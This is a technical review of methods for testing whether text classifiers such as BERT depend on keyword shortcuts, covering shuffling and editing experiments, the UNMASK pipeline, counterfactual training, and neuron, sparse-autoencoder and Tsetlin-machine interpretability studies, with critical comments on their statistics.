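The crudest edit keeps all the words and destroys their order. A single-word model gives the same answer before and after, so a network whose answers survive shuffling behaves much like one. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, tried this with fine-tuned versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on tasks from GLUE, a popular set of language-understanding tests. They kept only examples that a model had classified correctly, with equal numbers of both labels, and rearranged one sentence in each. Accuracy therefore started at 100%, and would fall to 50% if the task depended entirely on word order. They defined a model's sensitivity to word order as

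s = (100 − p) / 50,

where p is the accuracy after shuffling, in percent. The table shows p for four of the tasks, averaged over the three models.

| Task | Single words shuffled | Three-word pieces shuffled | Two nouns swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA: is the sentence grammatical? | 50.7% | 56.4% | 71.8% |
| RTE: does the sentence follow from a passage? | 75.7% | 85.2% | 85.9% |
| SST-2: is the film review positive? | 84.0% | 90.6% | 97.8% |
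| QNLI: does the text answer the question? | 89.4% | 95.3% | 94.3% |

Sensitivity to word order is 0.99 for grammar and 0.32 for film reviews. RoBERTa labelled "the film's performances are thrilling" positive with a reported confidence of 1.00, and was just as confident about the shuffled version, "the film thrilling performances are 's".

Pham and colleagues argue that a system that understands language should reject a scrambled sentence or do no better than chance on it. That seems too strict for film reviews, since most people would guess that the scrambled sentence is praise, and the classifier has to choose a label. Its high confidence is harder to justify. Shuffling the words in SST-2 sentences lowered average confidence only from 0.99 to 0.96, but a careful reader would surely be less confident about a shuffled sentence than an intact one.

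Shuffling also can't show whether a classifier relies on one word, such as "thrilling", or adds up small amounts of evidence from twenty words. Pham and colleagues looked for signs of reliance on a single word, and found that the polarity of one salient word matched the label of the whole SST-2 sentence at least 60% of the time. Guessing would be right about half the time, so this is only modest evidence that single words decide the result.

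For news topics, we would learn even less from the test. "The league sold shares to investors" and "Investors sold shares to the league" both belong in Business, so even a classifier that used word order correctly would give them the same label.

Nie, Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Analyzing Compositionality-Sensitivity of NLI Models*, rearranged words in ways that change the correct label. They paired each of 971 sentences from SNLI with a copy that had its subject and object swapped, as in "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog". People labeled 84% of a sample of these pairs as contradictions. Seven networks, none of them a pretrained transformer, labeled between 85% and 99.7% of the pairs as entailments, missing the effect of word order on meaning.

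Training on such pairs fixed only the fault they targeted. After Nie and colleagues added 20,000 subject–object swaps to each training pass, one network's accuracy on new swaps rose from 2.1% to 99.1%. Its accuracy rose only from 4.8% to 6.5% on another test, in which an adjective describes one noun in the first sentence and a different noun in the second.

Shuffling the words in the training text shows how much a task requires word order, rather than how a normally trained network works. When Nie and colleagues shuffled the words during training, the same network's score on ordinary SNLI pairs fell only from 88.2% to 86.8%. *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021) describes similar experiments with RoBERTa, in which correct word order during fine-tuning was especially important for CoLA, RTE and the paraphrase recognition test PAWS.

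Nie and colleagues also proposed a test that requires no editing. They selected existing examples for which a bag-of-words model gives a wrong label high probability, and compared the networks on those. Networks that resemble bag-of-words models did worst, those that read words in sequence did better, and those that use grammatical structure did best. A developer could do the same for news by collecting the AG News test items that naive Bayes confidently gets wrong. Some of these will be stories about league finances, but others will have doubtful labels, so the developer would need to read them before drawing conclusions from the scores.

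### Deleting all but a few words

A tester can remove "league" from an item to see whether the classifier needs the word, or remove everything else to see whether the word is enough. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) takes the second approach with a method called input reduction, in which a program repeatedly deletes the word it estimates matters least, as long as the prediction stays the same. Most of the resulting fragments made no sense to people, yet the models remained confident, sometimes more so than on the full text. When the program tried several orders of deletion, it found extremely short fragments with little or no loss of confidence.

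Even if a fragment is enough to produce a prediction, the classifier may have relied on something else in the full text. A classifier must also choose a category for any input. If a news classifier answers World when given a blank text, a program that removes words can cut a World item down to almost nothing without changing the answer, and the last remaining word may not be a keyword. Researchers should therefore check the classifier's answer to a blank text first.

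These fragments are also unlike anything in the training data, so ordinary training does not lower the network's confidence on them. The second penalty in MASKER trains the classifier to make low-confidence predictions when little except keywords remains.

### From a suspected pattern to a tested edit

Better edits produce normal sentences and leave the correct label unchanged, but writing them by hand is slow. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automated the whole procedure, from finding suspicious patterns to retraining the classifier. Its main experiment used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with the same three labels as SNLI.

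The language model GPT-4o first reads 5,000 training examples in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes up to five surface patterns per batch. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any example. One line checks whether the second sentence contains "never", "no", "not" or another word from a list of negations. GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns for MNLI. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, then checked the code and the program removed duplicates, leaving 172 patterns.

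The program then runs every pattern on all 5,000 examples and tests its link with each label. For negation and contradiction, it counts four kinds of example: contradictions with a negation, contradictions without one, other pairs with a negation, and other pairs without one. From these counts it computes the odds ratio,

odds ratio = (odds of the label when the pattern is present) / (odds of the label when it is absent).

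The odds ratio for negation was 2.86. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce counts at least this uneven, given the same totals. It serves the same purpose as the z-test of Gardner and colleagues but stays accurate when the counts are small. A correction for the large number of tests keeps the expected share of false discoveries at 5%.

A pattern must also pass the test on a separate 30% of the examples, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5 both times. This guards against patterns that look good only because the program tried so many. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten patterns that scored best on a combination of odds ratio, frequency and how often they indicate the right label.

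The steps so far have examined only the data. The next step tests the classifier on examples where the pattern and the label disagree, such as pairs that contain a negation but aren't contradictions. If the classifier mislabels these as contradictions more often than it does pairs without a negation, the pattern remains a candidate. This result nearly meets the definition of a keyword shortcut, but something else in those pairs might cause the errors, so the last step is to edit the text.

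GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new text without knowing what the label should be. If either check fails, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again. For each accepted edit, the program computes

Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text),

where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the pattern's label. Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as exploited if the probability falls by more than three percentage points on average and a statistical test puts the odds of such a result by chance below 1%.

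### Nine patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa

All ten patterns passed the check on examples where pattern and label disagree. The edits confirmed nine of them for BERT and six for RoBERTa, the same ones in all three training runs. The table shows six of the ten. Its average changes appear to be for BERT, since RoBERTa's were smaller than three points for the fourth and fifth patterns.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Average Δp, in points | BERT | RoBERTa |
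|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | yes | yes |
| The second sentence contains a negation | contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | yes | yes |
| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long as the first | neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | yes | yes |
| Opposite absolute words, such as "all" and "none", in the two sentences | contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | yes | no |
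| "And", "but" or "however" in the first, "never" or "always" in the second | contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | yes | no |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | no | no |

The last pattern has the strongest link with its label, but the edits didn't confirm that either network uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava are right that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it, but the result they take as evidence is a poor example. The average drop of 7.4 points was larger than the drop for the pattern above it, which passed. The test had only 27 edited pairs and, by their own calculation, only a 34% chance of detecting the effect, so we don't know whether BERT uses the pattern.

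The difference between the two networks is better evidence. BERT and RoBERTa were given the same edited texts. For three of the contradiction patterns, BERT's probability fell by about seven to ten points, while RoBERTa's fell by less than three. A table of word counts could not have predicted this difference, because both networks had the same training data.

A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits, 50 to sentence pairs and 50 to online comments, and found that the label had stayed the same in 45 of the pairs and 49 of the comments. In the five doubtful pairs, the edit had softened the text, for example from "never" to "rarely". If five edits in fifty lowered the probability of the original label by 80 points and the other 45 had no effect, the average drop would be eight points, about as large as the one for negation. This is an extreme case, because the reviewer found no outright reversal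 of a label. RoBERTa's results also make it less likely that softened sentences caused BERT's drops, since they should have affected both models.

Other edits may have removed too little. In one published example, the first sentence says that Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the form of a pagoda. The second says that neither may, "because no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o rewrote the second sentence to say that the temples "cannot" use the form because the style is unknown. The code counts the negation as removed only because "cannot" is missing from its list. If BERT treats "cannot" much like "no", the measured effect of negation is too small.

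GPT-4o also removed several patterns at once when they occurred in the same text, so Δp is an upper limit on what each pattern contributes, as Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge. The conclusion that BERT relies on at least one of the nine patterns is better supported than any of the nine separate figures.

### Why no sentiment words turned up

Ravuru and Srivastava also tried the procedure on BERT classifiers for two collections of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB. The ten highest-scoring patterns in each collection were nearly all lists of words like "terrible" and "excellent". Five of the SST-2 patterns and eight of the IMDB patterns were common enough to test with edits, and none counted as exploited. Removing them changed the probability of the label by an average of 0.26 points for SST-2 and 0.67 for IMDB.

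Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, because sentiment words express what the classifier is supposed to detect. They conclude that BERT has learned to ignore these correlations and uses what matters for the task instead, but this doesn't follow from the result. An edit had to keep the review negative, so GPT-4o could remove "terrible" only by expressing the same opinion differently. If BERT still classifies the review as negative, it doesn't depend on "terrible" in particular, but it may still rely on single words, including whichever one GPT-4o chose as a replacement. IMDB reviews also average 231 tokens, which is long enough to contain several other unfavourable words.

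The results for online comments make the explanation look even weaker. On CivilComments, the pattern with the largest effect was a list of insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing them lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 66.8 points, even though insults express toxicity much as "terrible" expresses dislike. The difference may come more from the rewriting. A reviewer can easily condemn a film without the word "terrible", and BERT will classify most of the alternatives as negative. A comment that is still hostile without its insults may contain little that BERT classifies as toxic. GPT-4o may also have removed other toxic cues in the same edit.

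Another experiment suggests that BERT uses these patterns. When Ravuru and Srivastava erased the directions in BERT's internal representation that corresponded to the eight IMDB patterns, accuracy fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. They call this a coarser intervention, and it probably removed much other information about sentiment, but the drop would still be surprising if BERT didn't use the patterns.

The film review test also does not measure whether a classifier relies on words like "spielberg", which correlate with praise without expressing it. The twenty patterns include no actor's or director's name, because the selection favours patterns that are both strong and common. A classifier could rely on dozens of rarer names and still produce the same null result.

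The opposite problem can occur with very common patterns, because the procedure discards any that occur in more than 90% of a label's examples, on the assumption that they are part of the label's definition. This didn't affect the film reviews, where the most common pattern occurred in 49% of the negative ones. But nearly all the real articles in Verma's collection of real and fake news contain the name "Reuters", so with this filter on, UNMASK would discard one of the clearest shortcuts in this field before testing whether the classifier uses it. The filter is optional, and anyone looking for keywords should read the list of what it removes.

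For topic classification, the choice of texts to edit also matters. The edited examples in the MNLI experiment were ones where the pattern and the label agreed. The equivalent for "league" would be to replace it with "competition" in Sports items, and BERT would probably still classify them as Sports. Editing Business items that contain "league" would be more revealing. If replacing the word with "group" greatly lowers the probability of Sports, the classifier was giving "league" too much weight in a story where the other words pointed to Business.

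### Retraining on balanced groups

Because each pattern is a piece of code, a developer can also use it to sort the training data. One pattern and three labels give six groups, such as contradictions with a negation and contradictions without one. If the developer takes the same number of examples from each group, the pattern no longer predicts the label. In one method, the developer retrains only the network's last layer on these balanced examples.

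On CivilComments, this raised worst-group accuracy, measured over eight identity groups and two labels, from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. Kirichenko and colleagues had reached 70.1% in 2023 using hand-labelled groups. BERT's average accuracy fell by 1.6 points.

The same method failed on sentence pairs. BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell by 3.4 points, and its accuracy on the worst combination of label and negation fell from 62.1% to 37.9%. A method that trains a simple classifier on the patterns alone did better there. It gives less weight to examples that this classifier gets right, so that the main network has to learn something else. It also gives more weight to rare combinations of pattern and label.

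Ravuru and Srivastava tested the result on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that share many words, where the second sentence follows from the first (an entailment) in only half the pairs. Ordinary BERT scored 52.4%, barely above guessing, because it labeled nearly every pair an entailment. The new method made BERT less dependent on shared words and raised its score by 12.58 points to 65.0%. RoBERTa started at 74.5% and gained 4.1 points. Shared words still often misled the retrained BERT, which was right on only 19% to 55% of the pairs that weren't entailments, depending on how the sentences overlapped.

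A simpler search for patterns did nearly as well as UNMASK in some cases. It selected the ten single words with the highest PMI. With the same statistical tests and the same retraining of BERT's last layer, these words gave a worst-group accuracy of 68.2% on CivilComments, 3.7 points below UNMASK. With the method that downweights easy examples, they did better than UNMASK even without the tests, at 69.3% against 66.0%.

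### Training on reviews with reversed opinions

Edits can also provide new training examples. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) starts from the negative review "This was a free book that sounded boring to me". Free books get many bad reviews, so a classifier learns to treat "free" as a negative word. Wang and Culotta's program replaces "boring" with "interesting" and changes the label to positive, so "free" now occurs once under each label. If the program could do this for every review containing "free", the word would no longer predict the label.

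To choose which words to replace, the program matches sentences with similar contexts, as in their other study, but here it looks for pairs with opposite labels, such as "Fantastic film" and "Terrible film". It accepts a word if the best match has a similarity above 0.95. Of the 32 words it accepted for film reviews, people judged 27 to be genuine sentiment words. The program then looks up antonyms of the accepted words and keeps those whose weights in the original classifier have the opposite sign.

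Wang and Culotta tested the classifiers on reviews that people had rewritten, with as few changes as possible, to reverse the opinion. The table gives the accuracy of logistic regression on the original test reviews, then on the rewritten ones.

| Training data | Film reviews | Kindle book reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews only | 81.6% / 61.5% | 88.8% / 51.4% |
| With automatic edits, words found by the program | 74.2% / 74.4% | 86.6% / 62.4% |
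| With automatic edits, words chosen by people | 77.3% / 85.7% | 75.2% / 72.0% |
| With edits written by people | 81.8% / 86.9% | not tested |

On the rewritten book reviews, the original classifier did little better than guessing. In one example, it labelled the short film review "Really good movie" negative because "good" had a weight of only 0.231 and "movie" had a weight of −0.236. Reviewers in this collection tend to write "film" in positive reviews and "movie" in negative ones. After training with edited reviews, the classifier gave "good" a weight of 0.714 and "movie" a weight of 0.028, and it labelled the review positive.

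The automatic edits also reduced accuracy on the original reviews, and much of this loss probably comes from the quality of the edits. One of them turned "The whole movie consists of terrible dialogue" into a sentence about "pleasant dialogue", which few reviewers would write. Wang and Culotta instead attribute the loss to giving up correlations that hold in the original data, but the edits written by people improved accuracy on the rewritten film reviews even more without reducing it on the original ones.

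An LSTM also benefited less from the automatic edits. When it was trained on edits to words the program had found, its accuracy rose by 3.7 points on the rewritten film reviews but fell by 12 points on the original ones. The classifiers may have improved mainly on this kind of text, since both the training edits and the test edits reverse opinions by changing a few words. Similarly, the network that Nie and colleagues trained on subject–object swaps had learned mainly to handle that kind of edit.

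The method is difficult to apply to news because topic words such as "league" have no antonym. Wang and Culotta suggest replacing a topic word with one from another topic, such as changing "watch the game" to "watch the debate" to turn a sports story into a political one. This may work in a short headline, but a longer item would still contain other sports words, so the new label would often be wrong.

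### Removing keywords from a prompt

When a large language model classifies by following a prompt, researchers can also edit the instructions and leave the document unchanged. In *Text Classification via Large Language Models*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2023) asked a GPT-3 model to list clues, reason from them and then choose a label. The prompt named clues such as keywords and phrases, context, tone and references, and included 16 worked examples.

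Sun and colleagues removed one kind of clue at a time from the prompt to find out which ones mattered. Leaving out "keywords, phrases" lowered accuracy the most, from 96.80% to 96.21% on SST-2 and from 98.29% to 96.91% on R8, the set of Reuters stories in eight topics. They conclude that keywords play the key role in the model's predictions.

The differences are too small to support this. On SST-2, accuracy was 96.23% when the prompt left out context, which differs from the result without keywords by less than one of the 1,821 test sentences. On R8, the two results differed by 0.19 points, or about four stories. Every keyword also remained in the document, whether or not the prompt mentioned keywords. When Sun and colleagues removed the texts of the worked examples, accuracy fell by 4.5 points on SST-2 and 4.1 on R8, so the model depended far more on those texts.

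One of their examples suggests that asking for clues can even create a keyword shortcut. They gave the model the text "press the delete key" as a film review and asked whether it was positive or negative. With a plain prompt, the model answered "Neutral", which is sensible but wasn't one of the options. With the prompt that asks for clues, it picked out "delete key", reasoned that deleting something is negative, and labelled the text negative.

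## Neurons and sparse features in news classifiers

Editing a text shows whether a word affects a classifier's answer, but not how the network processes the word. To find that out, researchers record the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute for each input, and look for units that respond to something recognisable. A unit that responds to items containing "league" might be part of a keyword shortcut, but researchers would have to show that it responds to the word and not to sport in general, and that the rest of the network uses its output.

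### Labels for 64 neurons

The simplest units are neurons, each of which outputs a single number. Das, Dalal and Hitzler (2025), in *Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis on Labeled Text Data*, examined the 64 neurons in the last dense layer of an LSTM that scored 90% on AG News. Each of these neurons adds up all the previous layer's outputs, using its own weights, and turns a negative sum into zero.

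They ran the 7,600 test items through the network and recorded each neuron's highest activation. Items that reached at least 80% of this maximum formed the neuron's positive set, and items at 20% or below formed its negative set. From the positive set they took the words with the highest tf-idf scores and dropped those also common in the negative set. They then looked up the remaining words in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and used the most common noun meanings as the neuron's label.

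Many labels are easy to understand, such as "iraq, gaza_strip, baghdad", but some are odd because of WordNet. Two neurons got the label "oil, lipid, monetary_value", presumably because WordNet classes oil as a kind of lipid, though the news items were surely about oil prices. Eleven neurons got no usable label because they never activated or because their words matched no nouns in WordNet.

For each of the other 53 neurons, GPT-4 wrote 20 sentences that contained the label's concepts and 20 that didn't. Das and colleagues first tested the neurons on half of each set. A neuron passed if at least eight of the ten sentences with the concepts raised its activation above 80% of its maximum. They report that 31 neurons passed, though their full table lists 32. In a second test on the remaining sentences, 25 neurons passed again. Of these, 23 also responded significantly more strongly to sentences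 with the concepts than to those without. The table shows six of the 25.

| Neuron | Label | Activated by sentences with the concepts | Activated by sentences without them | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | iraq, gaza_strip, baghdad | 80% | 10% | −3.78 |
| 59 | league, association, activity | 100% | 20% | −3.78 |
| 55 | software, code, internet | 90% | 20% | −3.78 |
| 37 | space, attribute | 90% | 10% | −3.70 |
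| 38 | company, institution | 80% | 40% | −2.04 |
| 52 | company, institution | 80% | 30% | −1.51 |

The z values come from the Mann–Whitney test, which uses only the order of the activations. Pairing each of the ten sentences with the concepts with each of the ten without them gives 100 pairs. If U is the number of pairs in which the sentence without the concepts has the higher activation, then

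z = (U − 50) / √175,

where 50 is the number expected by chance and √175, or 13.2, is the typical size of a chance deviation. If U is 0, z is −3.78. The paper lists this value for 20 of the 25 neurons, which means that all ten sentences with the concepts activated the neuron more strongly than any of the ten without them. For neuron 52, 30 of the 100 pairs were in the wrong order.

Most of these perfect separations contradict the percentages next to them. Neuron 1 exceeded its threshold for eight of the ten sentences with the concepts and one of the ten without. That one sentence must have activated it more strongly than the two sentences with the concepts that fell below the threshold, so at least two pairs were in the wrong order. The same is true of 15 of the 20 neurons, assuming that both percentages use the same threshold, as the paper states. For neuron 1, the percentages are compatible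 with any z from −3.63 to −1.66, and a z of −1.66 would not be significant. The neurons clearly tend to respond more to sentences with their concepts, but some of the 23 results reported as significant may not be.

### Names, wars or World news

Even with correct statistics, the test would not show what the neurons respond to. A neuron labelled "iraq, gaza_strip, baghdad" could respond to those names, to reports of war, or to World news in general. GPT-4's sentences can't separate these possibilities because they had to contain the label's concepts, and the label itself came from words that were prominent in the positive set.

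Two kinds of headline would help show whether a neuron detects a keyword or a category. "Iraq's footballers reach Olympic semi-final" contains the name "Iraq" but belongs in Sports, while "Voters in Chile choose a new president" belongs in World but contains none of the three names. If a neuron responds only to the headline about Iraq, it is close to a keyword detector. If it responds only to the one about Chile, its label is misleading and it probably responds to the category.

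The labels give some reason to suspect that the neurons mostly register an article's category and that the labelling procedure then picks out the category's most typical words. Seven of the 25 neurons have the names from Iraq and Gaza in their labels, seven have words such as "league" and "game", eight have words such as "software" and "space", and three have "company, institution". These groups match the four categories of AG News. The dense layer is also close to the network's output, where training strongly favours separating the categories.

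The three company neurons performed worst, and two of them were the only ones whose results weren't significant. Companies appear in Sci/Tech news as well as Business news, so "company" indicates its category less reliably than "baghdad" does. The sentences may also have contributed to the weak results, because it is hard to write ten ordinary news sentences that don't involve a company or institution.

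Das and colleagues conclude that concepts activate neurons and that the neurons influence the output, but they tested only the first claim, since they didn't switch off any neurons. Doing so would have taken little computation. If only the output layer follows the 64 neurons, each neuron adds its activation times a fixed weight to each category's score. Suppose neuron 1 has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 for World. Setting its activation to zero lowers the World score by 1, and one can check whether the item then moves to another category. Because seven neurons respond to similar items, switching off one might change very few answers, so a careful test would also switch off all seven together.

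### From 768 numbers to 6,144 features

Single neurons are often hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate them. It is a second network that takes the activations of the network under study, re-expresses them with a larger set of units, and then rebuilds the original activations from those units. Researchers call these units features. In the version that both of the following studies used, the calculation is

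z = TopK(W₁h + b₁)
ĥ = W₂z + b₂,

where h is the list of activations for one token, z is the list of feature values, and ĥ is the rebuilt version of h. The matrices W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ are learned. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets all the others to zero. Training makes the difference between h and ĥ as small as possible. Each feature has its own column in W₂, which is a direction in the space of activations. A feature with a value of 5 adds five times its column to the rebuilt activations.

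Without a limit on active features, an SAE with more features than inputs could copy the activations, and its features would be no easier to understand than neurons. When only a few features can be active for each token, training favours features that match recurring patterns in the data, such as sports scores. Nobody has to define these patterns in advance, but a person may not recognise them.

Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this method to a BERT classifier trained on AG News. BERT represents each token at the chosen layer by 768 numbers. Their SAE had 6,144 features, at most eight of which could be active for any one token. An item of 40 tokens can therefore activate up to 320 different features.

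Some features were very specific. One responded to the first number in the score of a game, and others responded to mentions of two Nintendo game consoles, to hostages, or to emotions in financial news. A feature for sports statistics was active almost exclusively in items that BERT correctly classified as Sports. These distinctions are finer than those in the labels of the 64 neurons, and the feature for scores can't be a keyword in the usual sense, because the numbers vary from game to game.

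Other features had no clear meaning. Five doctoral students who worked on interpretability each explored the features for half an hour, and some doubted the quality of the SAEs. The students also found that a feature's activation could change when they tested a few words from an example without the rest of the text. A token's activations depend on the rest of the item because BERT's attention heads move information between words. A feature that mostly responds to one word may therefore also depend on that word's context.

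### "Shuttled" and "weapons"

One feature responded most strongly to the Space Shuttle. Its highest activations were on "shuttle" in items about missions such as that of Atlantis, all in Sci/Tech. At activations between 1.94 and 2.82, on a scale that reaches about 8, the examples were more mixed, including a space probe passing Venus and the word "shuttled" in a World item unrelated to space.

BERT still classified that item correctly as World. The feature seems to have reacted to the form of the word, but any push this gave BERT towards Sci/Tech was too weak to change the classification. A headline about the spacecraft SpaceShipOne also activated the feature weakly, and both BERT's prediction and the headline's AG News label were World. An active feature is therefore a poor guide to a single item's category, especially when the activation is weak.

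Another feature gives a more worrying example, which Kerrigan and colleagues don't discuss. It activated most strongly on words like "bombs" and "weapons", nearly always in reports about nuclear arms. One exception was an item about people "using 'em as weapons", which AG News labels Business and BERT classified as World. If the word is figurative there, this could well be a keyword shortcut. Replacing "weapons" with "tools" would be an easy test, but so far the only evidence is that the feature was very active in one misclassified item.

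Interpreting a feature from only a few words around each activation is also risky. The weaker examples for the Space Shuttle feature include "like something from the USS Enterprise", which the paper interprets as the aircraft carrier. In a Sci/Tech item, it more likely refers to the starship in *Star Trek*, which would make the activation less strange. The students asked to see the full items for this reason, and because they couldn't otherwise tell whether BERT or the label was wrong.

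With thousands of features, people need help choosing which to examine. Kerrigan and colleagues take all the items that activate a feature and calculate, for example, what percentage of them are labeled Sci/Tech but classified by BERT as Business. Ranking the features by this percentage shows which are most closely linked to that error. An item counts if even one token activates the feature, however weakly, so the item with "shuttled" counts as much as a report on a shuttle launch.

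These rankings are correlational. A feature for game scores will be active in Sports items whether or not BERT's later layers use it. To learn whether a feature contributes to the answer, one has to change its value and run the rest of the network.

### Switching features off

Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for seven language models and four text collections, including AG News. They used the activations of a single token that sums up the whole text just before classification. To test a feature, they set its value to zero, rebuilt the activations and ran the rest of the model. They then counted how often the predicted category changed, using only texts in which the feature had been active. Including all texts would make a rare feature look unimportant even if it was decisive whenever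 it appeared.

They compared an ordinary SAE with their own version, ClassifSAE. In ClassifSAE, a simple classifier has to reproduce the language model's prediction from a small subset of the features, which encourages the SAE to put the information relevant to the categories in that subset. A penalty also discourages features from being active in more than 10% of the texts. HI-Concept, an earlier method, trains its features to have a large effect on the prediction when removed. Each method had to find 20 features. The table gives the results on AG News.

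| Method | Share of items activating a feature, BERT | Predictions changed, BERT | Predictions changed, GPT-J (6 billion weights) | Predictions changed, Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 24.2% | 0.9% | 4.5% | 10.6% |
| ClassifSAE | 9.6% | 14.3% | 24.3% | 17.5% |
| HI-Concept | 33.5% | 53.0% | 33.6% | 12.8% |

For BERT, removing an active feature of the ordinary SAE changed fewer than 1% of predictions. The features did contain the relevant information, because BERT gave the same answer for 98.6% of the items when the rebuilt activations replaced the real ones. Removing one feature probably had little effect because several features carried the same information.

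Another experiment supports this explanation. Le Bail and colleagues assigned each feature to the category in which it was most active, then removed a growing share of a category's features from Pythia, a language model with a billion weights. When they had removed only a small share, accuracy fell much less with the ordinary SAE's features than with ClassifSAE's. Once they had removed all of them, accuracy had fallen by about the same amount for both.

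A feature can have a large effect on predictions and still be hard to interpret. HI-Concept's features changed over half of BERT's predictions, but each was active in a third of the items on average, more than any single category contains. Such a feature may represent little more than a likely category, such as Sports. Le Bail and colleagues also measured the similarity in meaning among texts that activate the same feature, and ClassifSAE did better than HI-Concept for all seven models on AG News. The results come from one training run per method, so small differences mean little.

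The effect of removing a feature also depends on the size of the SAE. These results are for 20 features that cover the whole text, or about five per category. Kerrigan and colleagues' SAE has 6,144 features for individual tokens, and removing one, such as the feature for hostages, could have a much smaller effect. A feature with a convincing name is therefore not necessarily one that BERT depends on.

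### Networks that have to use their concepts

Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, avoided part of the problem by changing the classifier. They attached small modules to the layers of a pretrained transformer to reduce the activations to a limited number of values, which they called concepts. The output layer receives only these values. The training objective also favors concepts that are distinct from one another.

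To see which concepts the classifier used, the researchers removed those that most supported its prediction and compared the effect with that of removing the same number at random. On AG News, removing the supporting concepts lowered the probability of the predicted category by 39.5 percentage points more than removing random ones, which lowered it by about 0.1 points. Some difference was inevitable because the researchers chose concepts by how much they supported that prediction, so the size of the difference is more informative than its existence.

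It was only 4.9 points for a control network that had similar modules but was trained for accuracy alone. The control was about as accurate (94.1% against 94.4%), but its concept values were much more strongly correlated with each other. Like the ordinary SAE's low figures for BERT, this suggests that normal training spreads the same evidence over many units. If so, an ordinary news classifier is unlikely to have a single neuron that stands for "league", even if it relies heavily on the word.

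Ranjbar and colleagues warn that their test doesn't prove that each concept has a clean meaning. They named the concepts afterwards, based on typical phrases and with a language model's help. These phrases included profits and oil prices for Business, and teams and scores for Sports. Das and colleagues faced the same problem with their neurons.

### A news agency in a basketball report

Le Bail and colleagues give one example of an error linked to specific words. The text is a report by the news agency AFP on Lithuania's 94–90 win over the United States in Olympic basketball. Its AG News label is Sports, but Pythia classified it as World.

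Three of ClassifSAE's features were active, two associated with Sports and one with World. To find which words had activated them, Le Bail and colleagues used integrated gradients, this time measuring each word's influence on a feature instead of on the prediction. The World feature responded strongly to "(AFP) AFP", the agency's name as it appears at the start of the item. The researchers suggest that this pattern is common in World news and conclude that the feature led the model to the wrong category.

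This would be a clear keyword shortcut, because the agency's name has no bearing on whether a story is about basketball. The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Integrated gradients are sensitive to their settings, and Le Bail and colleagues themselves call gradient-based scores noisy. They also didn't report what happened to this item when they removed the World feature, or when they deleted "(AFP) AFP" from the text. The sentence contains two country names and the word "defeated", which could also have pushed the prediction towards World.

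The example shows a use for SAE features. They separated the evidence for the two categories and suggested an edit that would take seconds to test. Someone reading the item might never have suspected the agency's name, and a list of the words that most influenced the prediction could have mixed it with words that support Sports.

### "Nasdaq" or "NASA" for Sci/Tech

A Tsetlin machine classifies texts with logical rules that people can read without the help of a second network. These rules are called clauses, and one might be "contains 'league' and 'season' but not 'shares'". During training, rewards and penalties adjust small components called Tsetlin automata, which determine the words each clause includes. Every clause has a weight for each category. The machine adds up the weights of the clauses that are true of a text and assigns the text to the category with the highest total.

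In *Loss-Guided Tsetlin Machines*, Shende, Helin and colleagues (2026) trained Tsetlin machines on AG News with 8,000 clauses and a 2,000-word vocabulary, ignoring word order. They compared the usual training rule with two new ones based on a loss function, a formula for how bad a prediction is. One used cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct category, and the other used a variant less sensitive to wrong labels. The new rules calculate how the loss would change if each clause's output were reversed, and they update the clauses with the largest effects most often.

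The three versions had similar accuracy, at 88.9% for the usual rule, 89.7% for cross-entropy and 90.4% for the variant. To compare what the versions had learned, Shende and colleagues calculated how important each word was to each category. They added the weights of the clauses that require the word, subtracted the weights of those that require its absence, and scaled the results so that the highest possible value was 1.

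With the usual rule, the most important word for Sci/Tech was "nasdaq", a stock exchange, at 1.00. "Nasa" scored −0.59, so it apparently counted against Sci/Tech. With cross-entropy, "nasa" scored 1.00 and "nasdaq" only 0.06. The differences in other categories were just as large. "Coach" had the highest importance for Sports under both new rules but only 0.10 under the usual one, which gave higher importance to "phone" and "device". For Business, the usual rule gave high importance to "mosque" and the Iraqi city of Najaf, while "economy" was negative.

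"Nasdaq" makes some sense as a sign of Sci/Tech in AG News, since many technology companies are listed on that exchange and news reports often mention this. "Mosque" is harder to explain as a sign of Business. A classifier that only added up such word importances would surely do much worse than 88.9%, so they can't accurately summarize how the actual classifier decides.

The clauses are exact, but adding up their weights word by word loses how the words combine. Suppose a clause requires both "league" and "season" and has a weight of 4 for Sports. "League" gets 4 in the summary, yet the clause adds nothing to the Sports score of "The league sold shares to investors", because "season" is missing. The method also doesn't account for how often a clause is true, so a word could get a high importance from clauses with large weights that rarely apply to real news items.

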